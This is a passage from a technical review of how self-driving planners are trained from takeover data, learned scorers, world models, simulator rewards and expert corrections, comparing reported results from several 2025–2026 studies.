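$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\lambda \log \frac{e^{s_{i^*}}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Here $i^*$ is that closest candidate, and the sum leaves out the recorded path because picking it would be trivial. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in normal driving and after a takeover, and 0.1 in the six seconds before a takeover.

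The second loss applies only to those six seconds. It lowers the score of the recorded path, $s^*$, relative to the alternatives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UP}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^* - \tilde{s}}\right), \qquad \tilde{s} = \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}\right)$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average score of the $n$ alternatives. If the recorded path scores 2 points above this average, the loss is 2.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is only 0.13.

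Ren and colleagues call this an unpaired preference because it doesn't need pairs of a better and a worse plan. Pairing would mean claiming that the recorded path was better than a particular plan that the car never finished driving. When they tried paired preferences, the final policy succeeded in 76.31% of closed-loop tests, compared with 81.39% with the unpaired loss on the same cases.

The unpaired loss provides fairly weak information because it trains the scorer to rate the recorded path lower without indicating which alternative is better. The scorer therefore has to rank the alternatives mostly by what it learned from normal driving. The loss also treats every takeover as evidence against the recorded path, including the unnecessary takeovers that Ren and colleagues give as a reason not to imitate drivers.

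The scorer was also tested on ordinary human driving without takeovers. Its top choice was on average 1.56 m from the human's path over six seconds, much closer than a rule-based choice (3.76 m) but much farther than the closest available candidate (0.33 m). This test doesn't show how well the scorer ranks plans just before a takeover.

### Two ways to use the same scorer

In their main method, Ren and colleagues use the scorer only to choose new training targets. In the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate path replaces the recorded path if it scores more than 0.1 higher. This changes about 34% of the targets in that window. The policy then learns to imitate the revised targets, and the scorer never runs on the car.

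For comparison, they also trained the policy directly against the scorer. They froze the scorer, calculated what small change would raise the plan's score, and adjusted the policy accordingly.

The tests used scenes rebuilt from takeover logs that were not in the training data. The policy drove the simulated car, while other traffic repeated its recorded motion. "Bypass" means passing an obstacle while oncoming traffic limits the room, and "meeting" means encountering oncoming vehicles. The case counts per category below are derived from the reported percentages. The other figures are success rates in percent.

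| Method | Cut-in (245) | Meeting (57) | Bypass (49) | Junction (189) | Unprotected left turn (47) | All (587) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy | 86.94 | 61.40 | 40.82 | 67.72 | 42.55 | 70.87 |
| Direct imitation | 84.90 | 78.95 | 38.78 | 74.07 | 63.83 | 75.30 |
| Trained through the scorer | 88.16 | 73.68 | 36.73 | 76.72 | 70.21 | 77.34 |
| Scorer chooses targets | 92.65 | 82.46 | 51.02 | 77.25 | 72.34 | 81.60 |

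Training through the scorer lowered the success rate on bypasses from 40.82% to 36.73%, but that is a difference of only two cases (18 successes instead of 20), too few to conclude anything. The overall gap between the two uses of the scorer is 25 cases, which is more informative. Of these, 11 are cut-ins, seven are bypasses and five are meetings, while the two methods are almost equal at junctions and on left turns. Ren and colleagues report one figure per method, so it's unclear how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

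The tests also use log replay. The recorded traffic moved around a car that a human had just corrected, so the tests can't show how an earlier manoeuvre would play out in real traffic.

### Over-optimization of a learned scorer

Ren and colleagues suggest that training through the scorer moves the policy towards plans unlike those the scorer was trained on, and that its scores for such plans may be unreliable. Researchers call this over-optimization, meaning that the predicted score keeps rising after the real quality has stopped improving.

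Suppose a scorer is trained on examples of cars passing a parked van with between 0.5 and 1.5 m of clearance, in which more clearance was always better. It may learn to raise the score for each extra 10 cm. If it is only used to choose among plans with up to 1.5 m of clearance, the plan it selects will be a good one. If the policy can adjust its plan freely to raise the score, it will move the car farther from the van, to 2 m and then 3 m, until the car is in the path of oncoming traffic. The training examples included no such plan, so the scorer has not learned to lower the score for one.

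Like a learned scorer, a rule-based score such as PDMS leaves some aspects of driving unmeasured, but it checks unusual plans for collisions in the same way as common ones. A learned scorer can also misjudge the things it is supposed to measure, and training pushes the policy toward plans that the scorer overrates.

Choosing from a list is also a mild form of optimization. More candidates make it more likely that one gets a high score by mistake. In the takeover study, the success rate rose from 73.23% without random copies of the policy's plans to 81.48% with three copies of each, but fell to 78.62% with five. The drop is consistent with such scoring mistakes, although Ren and colleagues conclude only that a larger pool doesn't guarantee better driving.

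The evidence for over-optimization in this study is indirect. The policy trained through the scorer still succeeded in 38 more cases than the deployed one. Direct evidence would be a predicted score that rises during training while closed-loop success falls, and Ren and colleagues don't report such a curve. Part of the gap may also come from where the changes apply. When they replaced targets at every point in autonomous driving where a candidate scored higher, success fell from 81.39% to 79.36%, even though the scorer was only choosing targets.

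To limit the problem, Jiang and colleagues use an imitation term and small updates, and train the scorer on a wide range of plans. Lin and colleagues keep the policy frozen and only select among its corrected plans. Another option is to retrain the scorer on the new policy's plans. This takes relatively little work if a program computes the labels, but a scorer based on takeovers would need people to drive with the new policy and intervene again.

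### World models that predict too few crashes

A learned model can also predict the future scene, which a rule then scores. *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model that divides the surroundings into 40 cm cubes and predicts what each cube will contain over the next three seconds if the car follows a given plan. The reward treats an overlap between the car's cubes and those of another road user as a collision. It also covers leaving the road, clearance under bridges, uneven ground, progress and speed.

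Scoring plans with a learned model has a serious problem, which Yan and colleagues call optimistic bias. Recorded drives almost never end in a crash, so the model learns to predict that drives end well. It may predict that a pedestrian in the path of the car will disappear, or that a lawn will turn into asphalt when the plan crosses it. Training on such predictions rewards the policy for dangerous plans.

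A benchmark of 450 short scenes with deliberately unsafe plans was built to measure the bias. The main measure looks at the space around the car's path and divides the volume occupied in both the predicted and correct scenes by the volume occupied in either, so the score falls if the model makes an obstacle disappear. Two existing world models, DOME and I²-World, scored 14.21% and 21.44%, and the corrected model scored 45.91%. A related measure checks whether other road users are still there and in the right place, and even the corrected model scored only 25.10%.

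The correction consists mainly of artificial failures. A program takes a safe recording and steers the car towards a road edge, a wall or another road user:

$$p_k = (1 - \gamma_k)\, p_k^{\text{inertial}} + \gamma_k\, p_k^{\text{intercept}}, \qquad \gamma_k = (k/K)^2$$

The first term continues the car's previous motion, and the second moves it toward the target. With $K = 6$ steps over three seconds, the target contributes 3% after half a second, 25% after 1.5 seconds and 100% at the end, so the car drifts into the failure instead of turning sharply. The program then recomputes the recorded scene from the car's new position. It made 1,800 such clips, which supplied one in five training samples. Yan and colleagues also changed the model to focus on the space along the plan and penalised predictions in which the car leaves the plan to avoid a crash.

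The artificial failures still use log replay, so the model learns what a collision looks like but not how people try to avoid one.

To test the effect on driving, they used each world model to train DiffusionDrive with GRPO and measured PDMS:

| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 88.1 |
| With uncorrected I²-World | 85.3 |
| With artificial failures added | 89.1 |
| With the changes to the model as well | 89.3 |
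| With the full reward as well | 89.8 |

The uncorrected model made the policy worse than no reinforcement learning. Too many artificial failures also made it worse. When half of the training samples were artificial, PDMS was 87.4, again below the score without reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the simplified physics of the artificial scenes.

*AD-R1* claims in its abstract to reduce safety violations substantially, but DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell only from 1.8% to 1.6%. Most of the gain came from staying on the road and making more progress, as it did when other groups trained on PDMS itself. The paper tested policies only on NAVSIM. Its world-model benchmark somewhat favours the model, because the same method generated the benchmark's unsafe plans and the failures used in training.

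For *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison collected 100 real dashcam scenes in which the recording car crashed. They gave each world model one image and the car's actual path, then checked by hand whether the generated video showed a collision. When the image came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. The team's own model, trained on both ordinary driving and real crash videos, did so in 86%.

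The most common error in Vista and GEM was that the car left its intended path, for example by stopping in time. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle never closed, or the other vehicle disappeared. Part of the difference may come from the footage, since the new model had trained on other videos from the same accident dataset. But the new model doesn't generate a crash for every clip from that dataset. On 50 safe clips from it, the model generated a false collision in 8%, compared with 2% for the other two models. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model exceeded 1%.

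Even a low rate of false collisions can matter when a world model provides rewards. Suppose that one in 1,000 candidate plans leads to a crash. A model that detects 86% of crashes and has a false-collision rate of 1% would wrongly penalise about 12 safe plans for every crash it catches. With a false-collision rate of 8%, it would penalise about 90. The Wisconsin team avoids some of this problem by using the model to choose between plans, not to train a policy.

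The test used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two policies proposed different plans and only one succeeded. Choosing with Vista gave an average PDMS of 0.637, choosing with the new model gave 0.783, and always choosing correctly would have given 0.959. If the failed plans all scored 0, Vista picked the right plan about 66% of the time and the new model about 82%.

The team also recorded six runs in which a human drove a research van slowly toward a pedestrian dummy on a cart. At ten moments in each run, the models chose between driving on and braking, and the human's action counted as correct. Before the dummy moved into the road, Vista was right every time and the new model was right 90% of the time. In its three errors, the new model chose to brake slightly too early. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model always chose to brake, while Vista did so only 30% of the time. The van never carried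 out the models' choices, so these runs tested only how well the models could choose from real camera images.

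## Rewards from executed driving in simulation

Developers can have a simulated car drive a plan instead of having a rule or a network estimate how it would turn out. If the car hits a pedestrian, the policy gets a penalty no matter what a scorer would have predicted. Each new decision starts from wherever the car ends up after the last one. However, the simulator's traffic, images and reward only approximate real driving.

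### One training cycle

For *RAD*, Gao and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of human driving and picked out 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They fitted a separate Gaussian-splatting scene to each clip, trained in 3,968 of the scenes and kept 337 for testing. Many copies of the policy drive at the same time, each in a randomly chosen scene, and repeat these steps:

1. The policy receives rendered camera images. The program draws one sideways and one forward movement at random from the policy's output probabilities, so the car sometimes does something unusual.
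2. A bicycle model computes the car's new position from the resulting speed and steering angle. Systems whose policy outputs a longer plan first use a controller to track it.
3. The simulator moves all other road users along their recorded paths and renders what the car's cameras would now see.
4. The program checks whether the car has hit a road user or a static obstacle, strayed too far from the human driver's path, or turned too far from the human's heading. Each of these brings a penalty and ends the drive.

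The program stores all states, actions and rewards. Training then alternates between four steps of reinforcement learning on this data and one step of imitation on human driving. These steps update only the image encoder and the planning part of the network, while the parts that detect lanes and road users stay fixed. After a set number of steps, every copy of the policy switches to the updated version and the cycle starts again.

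Most of the systems in this section use PPO for the update. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of action $a_t$, and $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that drove. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability reaches 12%. This limit is useful because the stored drives show what happened under the old policy and become less relevant as the policy changes.

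GRPO needs several candidates from the same starting point. A simulator can restart the scene and execute all of them, which isn't possible with a real car on a road. In the simplest version of GRPO, every action in a drive gets the same advantage, including sensible actions in a drive that ended in a crash.

### A reward based on progress

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, propose a reward with very few parts:

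$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in time step $t$. Each factor $p_t$ is 1, or lower if the car is breaking a minor rule such as the speed limit. A serious infraction ends the drive. The terminal penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the factor for speeding is 0.5. A car that speeds for the first 10% of the route collects 5 points, and if it then drives properly up to the 40% mark, it collects another 30. If it hits a van there, it loses 1 point and finishes with 34. Most of the loss is the 60 points it can no longer collect. A car that crashes at the 95% mark therefore loses only 6 points before discounting, even if it hits a pedestrian, whereas hitting a pedestrian halves a route's score on Bench2Drive. A flawless drive gets full marks under both the reward and the Bench2Drive score, but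 they can rank imperfect drives differently.

The simple reward used by Jaeger and colleagues replaces sums of many terms for speed, position and heading, which can have loopholes. Roach, an earlier planner trained by reinforcement learning, received a steady reward for driving at the right speed, and the right speed at a red light is zero. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach sometimes learned to wait through the green phase and collect the same reward at the next red light. Under their reward, the car can't collect more than 100 points however long it waits.

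The simple reward gives less guidance early in training, and it did worse than Roach's reward with small batches. With batches of 256 samples, the policy trained on the simple reward had a Driving Score of 21 on 36 CARLA routes, compared with 34 for Roach's. With batches of 1,024, the simple reward's score rose to 38, while Roach's fell to 2 because the policy got stuck standing still on many routes. A much larger run, with 300 million samples, reached 64. A planner with hand-written rules scored 73, but it had advance information about each scenario.

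### What rare crashes do to training

Suppose that a conflict with a pedestrian occurs once in 500 simulated drives. The probability that a batch of 100 drives contains none is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{100} \approx 0.82$$

It takes about 1,500 drives to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If every conflict ends in a crash with a penalty of 100, the average penalty per drive is 0.2. About 82% of 100-drive batches contain no crash and average 0, while the rest average at least 1, five times the true average. The standard deviation of the batch average is 0.45, more than twice the true average. Reducing it to a tenth of the true average would take batches of about 50,000 drives.

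The policy gradient has the same problem because it multiplies each action's contribution by an advantage estimated from these rewards. Most updates contain no information about the pedestrian and can favour driving a little faster. An occasional update makes a very large correction based on one crash and also penalises the car's other actions in that drive. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because it increases the noise by the same factor as the signal.

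A crash is also hard to attribute to one decision. Suppose a car keeps its speed as a pedestrian approaches the kerb, brakes two and a half seconds later, and hits the pedestrian half a second after that. The mistake was keeping its speed, and braking was right but too late. PPO usually divides the blame with generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

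Here $V(s)$ is the value function's prediction of the total future reward from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $\delta_t$ is how much better or worse step $t$ turned out than predicted, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back credit or blame for $\delta_t$ extends to earlier steps.

This example uses a crash penalty of 10, half-second steps, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. At the start of training, the value function predicts 0 everywhere, so the only prediction error occurs at the crash. Braking gets an advantage of −9 and keeping speed gets −5.3, so training discourages braking more strongly than keeping speed, which was the actual mistake. If the value function later learns that keeping speed in this situation lowers the expected reward from −1 to −9, keeping speed gets −8.5 and braking only −0.9. However, the value function can learn this only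 from crashes, which are rare.

### Choosing dangerous scenes

Developers can make conflicts more common by choosing which scenes the car drives in. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first trains a policy by imitation, then searches recorded drives for scenes where that policy fails. A simple simulator without images runs the policy's plan in each scene while the recorded traffic replays. If the car hits something or leaves the road, the scene goes into the training set. *World Engine* then rebuilds the scene with Gaussian splatting and uses a diffusion model to generate hundreds of variations in how the other road users move. Developers can steer these variations towards events such as a sudden lane change or a near-collision.

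If one in five drives in such scenes contains a conflict, a batch of 100 drives has 20 on average. But the policy then trains in a world far more dangerous than the real one, and could become too cautious in ordinary traffic. *World Engine* limits this by mixing in ordinary human driving and penalising the policy for moving too far from its imitation-trained version. On the public nuPlan data, this training improved driving in rare, dangerous scenes much more than doubling the human driving data did.

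*RAD* also trains in risky scenes, but this wasn't enough to make PPO work. Gao and colleagues added auxiliary objectives. After a penalty, these shift the policy in the direction that would have been better. If the car hits something ahead, training lowers the probability of all faster movements and raises that of all slower ones. If it hits an obstacle on the left, training favours steering right. One crash therefore provides information about many actions the car didn't take. Gao and colleagues also attribute penalties for collisions with road users to the choice of speed, and the other penalties to steering.

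| Training in *RAD* | Collision ratio in 337 test scenes |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 |
| PPO without the auxiliary objectives | 0.249 |
| Auxiliary objectives without PPO | 0.187 |
| Both, but no penalty for hitting road users | 0.238 |
| Both, with all penalties | 0.089 |

The last figure corresponds to 30 collisions, compared with 77 for imitation only. The headline claim that *RAD* has a third of the collision rate of imitation-trained policies refers to other imitation-trained policies, the best of which had a collision ratio of 0.270. PPO alone was no better than imitation, so much of the gain depends on hand-written knowledge about which way to steer or change speed. Without the penalty for hitting road users, the collision ratio was also close to that of imitation.

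### Training without rendering

Reinforcement learning runs much faster if the policy doesn't need images. *CaRL* trained its policy on 300 million samples in a week on one server with eight GPUs, because the policy receives a simple map-like view of the true positions of everything around it. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a simulator that also avoids images and runs 196,608 worlds in parallel on 96 GPUs. By contrast, Xiaomi's video-generating simulator produces just over one compressed frame per second on one GPU when generating seven camera views.

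The policy that learns in *DriveZero*'s simulator starts from random numbers, without any imitation. Its reward resembles that of *CaRL*:

$$r_t = h_t + (1 - d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110} \prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right)$$

where $h_t$ is a penalty for serious events such as collisions, $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ rate safety, rule-following and comfort between 0 and 1. Since they multiply, a car can't make up for a dangerous moment by driving comfortably. A drive lasts up to 110 steps, so perfect scores throughout add up to 1.

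On nuPlan's closed-loop tests, this policy averaged 93.0 out of 100 and scored higher than a replay of the human drivers' paths. It can't drive a real car directly because it needs perfect knowledge of its surroundings. Xiaomi therefore trained a second policy, which uses only cameras, to copy the first one's paths. The camera policy reached a PDMS of 94.8 on navtest, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 with additional simulated data. These scores are weaker evidence because the part of the camera policy that chooses between plans was trained on PDM scores. The copying step is imitation, so the camera policy doesn't learn from the consequences of its own driving.

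*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids rendering. Its policy takes recorded camera images from CARLA and outputs a path and a speed. A simulation that represents road users as boxes then runs for two seconds and computes a reward. The penalty is 50 points for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for hitting a vehicle or crossing a double solid line, and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Reinforcement learning applies only to the speed. For each scene, the policy samples 32 target speeds and compares their rewards. It learns the path mainly by imitation.

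*PerlAD* combines executed feedback with a counterfactual score. The simulated car moves for two seconds, but the policy never receives an image from the car's new position, and its next training example again comes from the recording. In this respect, *PerlAD* is closer to PDMS than to *RAD*. It differs from PDMS mainly in that a learned model predicts how other road users would respond to the car's plan.

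The method still did well when the policy drove in CARLA, with a Driving Score of 78.70 and a Success Rate of 57.27% on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. This shows that a policy can get good closed-loop results without training on images from its own driving. Raw2Drive, a policy trained with reinforcement learning by driving in CARLA itself, scored 71.36 and 50.24%. The two differ in much more than their training signal, so the comparison doesn't show that two-second simulations work better than full drives.

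*PerlAD* also tested its components on a subset of ten routes. With recorded traffic in training, replacing imitation of the speed with reinforcement learning raised the Driving Score from 32.81 to 65.01, and better coordination of path and speed raised it to 70.28. Using predicted reactions for part of the training raised the score to 74.00 and reduced collisions from 0.20 to 0.09 per 100 m, while the number of successful routes stayed at four. The benefit levelled off once about 30% of training samples had reactive traffic, which *PerlAD* attributes to recorded images covering too few situations for more reactive traffic to help. With ten routes, the exact point at which the gains stop is uncertain.

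### Generated worlds and a public tool

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a simulator in which a learned model generates the camera images. The policy proposes a path, a linear-quadratic regulator tracks it, and the model generates the next images from the car's new position, a map and the positions of obstacles. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for progress, staying on the road, time to collision, collisions and comfort. The time-to-collision term is 0 at three seconds or more and falls steadily to −1 at one and a half seconds, so the penalty begins before a crash occurs. The simulator detects collisions from the positions of the car and the obstacles, so it registers a crash even when the images don't show one.

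After PPO training in this simulator, the policy collided in 4 of 1,000 test scenes built from NAVSIM. Two policies without this training collided in 12 and 14. The trained policy's progress was 84.5%, almost the same as the 84.7% of the better of the two. If two policies were equally safe, a gap at least as large as that between 4 and 12 would still appear in about 8% of such comparisons. The test also used the same kind of generated world as the training, so it can't show whether the policy has adapted to that world's peculiarities.

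NVIDIA's open-source framework AlpaGym lets developers train their own policies this way. It connects the simulator AlpaSim to a system that distributes reinforcement learning over many GPUs, and it uses GRPO by default. The developer chooses the policy, scenes and reward. NVIDIA's example policy, Alpamayo 1.5, has 10 billion parameters and needs at least two GPUs for training. Each scene takes up about 1.5 GB, and the full public set about 1.5 TB. NVIDIA's guide explains how to run the training but doesn't report how much it improves driving.

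The guide's sample reward is the car's progress minus 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road and a small penalty for distance from the recorded path. Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1 over a drive, and a risky overtaking manoeuvre would add 0.5. The manoeuvre then raises the expected reward if the probability of a collision is below 5%. No sensible driver would accept a 5% chance of a collision to save time. NVIDIA presents the reward as a simple starting point and advises adding terms for the failures that developers observe.

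### Traffic that behaves differently from people

Other road users in these simulators follow recordings, fixed rules or learned models:

| System | What the policy sees in training | How other road users move |
|---|---|---|
| *RAD* | images rendered from rebuilt scenes | recorded paths |
| *CaRL* in CARLA | true positions on a map | CARLA's own traffic |
| *DriveZero*, first policy | true positions on a map | mostly a car-following rule for vehicles, recorded paths for pedestrians |
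| *PerlAD* | recorded images | recorded paths, later partly learned predictions |
| *World Engine* | images rendered from rebuilt scenes | learned model, car-following rule or recorded paths |

The choice between recorded and simulated traffic makes a large difference to scores. When Jaeger and colleagues replayed the human drivers' paths on nuPlan, the paths scored 93.5 in recorded traffic but only 80.3 among vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The collision score fell from 98.8 to 85.6. The simulated vehicles moved differently from the recorded ones, and the replayed car couldn't adjust. *CaRL*'s policy scored about the same in both kinds of traffic.

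If the policy brakes for a pedestrian and the recorded driver didn't, a replayed car behind won't react and will hit the policy's car. *RAD* then ends the drive with a penalty, and its auxiliary objective for a collision from behind favours speeding up. A real driver behind would probably have braked, so training can discourage the policy from braking for pedestrians. An example in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* may have a similar cause. A policy without closed-loop training waits behind a stopped vehicle until another car hits it from behind, while the trained policy overtakes. The change counts as a safety improvement, but on a real road the car behind would normally stop too.

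Pedestrians are often the least realistic road users in simulation. *DriveZero* replays their recorded motion, although most vehicles react. Road users who appear later in the recording enter the scene only if the car is within 5 m of the human driver's recorded position at that moment, which prevents people from appearing right in front of the car. But at 10 m/s, a car half a second behind the human driver is already 5 m away, so a policy that slows down early may never meet the pedestrian it should have slowed down for.

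Learned traffic can react to the car, but a reaction that avoids a collision isn't necessarily realistic. *PerlAD* changed the car's speed in 200 recorded scenes, mostly by making it brake suddenly, and checked whether the predicted road users ran into it. There were collisions in 70 scenes, compared with 147 and 166 for the two alternatives tested. This shows that the predictions respond to the car, but not how often real drivers would have crashed in those scenes. A policy would need that information to learn how risky sudden braking is.

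*DriveZero* can also let copies of the policy drive the surrounding vehicles. Xiaomi uses this version for driving on real roads, although it brought little benefit on nuPlan. The test vehicles in nuPlan follow a simple rule, so the benchmark can't measure how well a policy handles more realistic traffic.

### Images and rewards as approximations

Gaussian splatting works best for rigid objects such as parked cars. Gao and colleagues report that it renders dark scenes poorly, as well as pedestrians, whose shape changes as they walk. A policy trained on such images may learn to recognise pedestrians by their rendering errors, or fail to recognise them at all, and tests in the simulator alone can't reveal either problem. *CaRL* avoids camera images but leaves the transfer to real cars for future work.

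Hand-written rewards also leave out much of what makes driving good, so several systems add a reward for staying close to the human driver's path. *RAD* penalises any large deviation from it, which can include a sensible detour around an obstacle the human didn't face. *PerlAD* lowers the reward by the car's distance from the recorded path because its rules don't cover behaviour such as slowing for a stop sign. Removing this term lowered the Driving Score on the ten test routes from 74.00 to 65.66. These rewards come from executed driving, but they still partly measure similarity to a human who may have faced a different situation.

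### Evidence from real roads

The most direct evidence comes from *World Engine*, which also applied its method to a production driver-assistance system. The starting policy had trained on more than 80,000 hours of human driving. Reinforcement learning in rebuilt and varied scenes reduced the policy's collision rate by up to 45.5% in an industrial simulator with over 10,000 scenarios. The policy then drove about 200 km on real roads without a human having to take over.

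This shows that the trained policy can drive a real car, but 200 km is too short to measure safety. A system that needs a takeover every 67 km on average would still drive 200 km without one about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that takeovers happen less than once per 10,000 km would require 30,000 km without any. Dangerous encounters with pedestrians are even rarer than takeovers, so almost all the evidence that the training prevents them comes from the simulator.

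*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* compared six versions of a policy in its simulator and in real cars. The versions ranked in the same order in both settings on two problems, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one scale counts failures and the other successes. With only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the weaker correlation runs from about −0.1 to −0.98. The simulator may be good for choosing between versions, but the comparison doesn't establish that its collision rates match those on the road or that it ranks policies correctly around pedestrians.

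*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes another policy that trained on its own driving in a generated world and then ran in a real driver-assistance system. The policy learned by imitating human decisions, without a reward, so the result supports training on generated images but provides little evidence about whether rewards from simulated crashes carry over to real roads.

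## Corrections from experts and human drivers

When a simulated car crashes, the penalty shows that something went wrong but not what the car should have done. An expert can provide this information. As the policy drives, a program records the states it reaches, and the expert gives the right action for each one. The policy learns by imitating those actions, so training needs no reward. The expert can be a person, a hand-written program that knows the true position of everything in the simulator, or another trained policy.

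### DAgger

The standard algorithm is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A policy first learns from the expert's own drives. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The current policy drives. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, so that the car doesn't spend all its time in states that a better policy would never reach.
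2. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the car visited.
3. The program adds these labelled states to all the earlier ones.
4. A new policy learns to imitate the expert on the whole collection.

After the last round, developers keep whichever policy did best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A human supplied the correct steering for each game image. When the policy trained only on the human's laps, more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one new lap per round, the kart no longer fell off.

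### How fast errors add up

Suppose a drive has $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ the expert. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the states on the expert's drives, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is instead the share of disagreements in the states that the policy itself reaches, then

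$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T \epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert does all the driving afterwards.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound for imitation on logs allows an extra cost of 100, which is the highest cost a drive can have, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound for visited states allows an extra cost of $u$, which is 1 if a mistake adds cost only on the step where it happens.

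In a bad case for imitation on logs, the policy's first mistake takes the car off the route and the policy never finds its way back. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, it is still on the route after $t$ decisions with probability $0.99^t$, so it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the route on average. A policy that returns to the route straight after each mistake spends an average of one step off it.

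The two values of $\epsilon$ aren't interchangeable, because a 1% error rate is harder to achieve on the states a policy reaches, which are more varied than those in a log. The bounds also describe the worst case, and imitation on logs often does much better than that.

For driving, the most important assumption is that the expert can recover, which keeps $u$ small. An expert can easily steer back a car that has drifted 30 cm towards the kerb. But a car at 50 km/h needs about 12 m to stop even under hard braking. If it is 8 m from a pedestrian, the expert correctly labels the state with braking, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. In such cases $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over imitation on logs disappears. The labels that can prevent the collision are for the states a second or two earlier, which DAgger includes because the expert labels the whole drive.

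DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of its policies meets the bound for visited states to within a constant. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex, so for driving policies the theory supports training on visited states but doesn't guarantee the result.

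### A teacher that needs no images

A human expert would have to label every state in every round. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human with a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher receives only a map and the outlines of other road users, so its training needs no rendering. It drove 22 million short episodes in about a day on one GPU. It is rewarded for progress along the route and penalised for collisions and for leaving the road, but the episode continues after either event. The teacher therefore also learns to recover from bad situations, as the bound requires of an expert.

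The camera policy then drives in the simulator AlpaSim, through scenes rebuilt from real recordings. For each state the policy reaches, a program copies that state into the teacher's simulator, where the teacher drives on for a few seconds. The teacher's path becomes the target plan for that state. Unlike DAgger, *OPTED* discards old data and trains on the 512 most recent drives.

Da Col and colleagues applied this to two existing policies, LTFv6, a TransFuser model, and VaVAM, which builds on a video generator. In their 441 test scenes, a drive scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded route. Otherwise it gets full marks for covering 80% of the route. The average scores, in percent, were:

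| Training | LTFv6 | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| Released policy | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Imitation of human logs, with rendered images | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Own driving, with a path back to the human's as the target | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Own driving, with the teacher's path as the target | 41.8 | 37.1 |

Plain imitation alone raised VaVAM's score by 21 points, so much of its 33-point gain may come from adapting to rendered images and the new scenes. Adaptation can't explain LTFv6's gain, because plain imitation halved that model's score.

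LTFv6 improved mostly at staying on the road. It caused a collision in 10.2% of scenes before the training and 23.4% after. Da Col and colleagues point out that the trained policy drives farther before something ends the drive, and that the distance between collisions is about the same. Even by that measure, training on the labels didn't make it better at avoiding other road users.

VaVAM doesn't receive the car's speed, and on fast roads it proposes plans that would need impossibly hard braking, which the default controller turns into swerves. Changing the controller to limit the combined braking and cornering forces raised the trained VaVAM's score from 37.1 to 50.6. This 13.5-point gain is larger than the 11.9-point gain from the teacher's labels over plain imitation.

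### What the teacher saves

Da Col and colleagues compared labels with rewards directly, using a policy that receives positions instead of images. With the teacher's labels, the policy reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 drives. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point needed 6.2 million. They didn't run this comparison with the camera policies, for which reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation. Labelling 32 scenes took 13.5 seconds, while rendering and driving them with VaVAM took 524 seconds on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, 6.2 million drives would take over three years.

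Using the teacher reduces the amount of rendered driving but not the total amount of driving, because the teacher needed 22 million episodes first. One teacher can label states for any number of camera policies.

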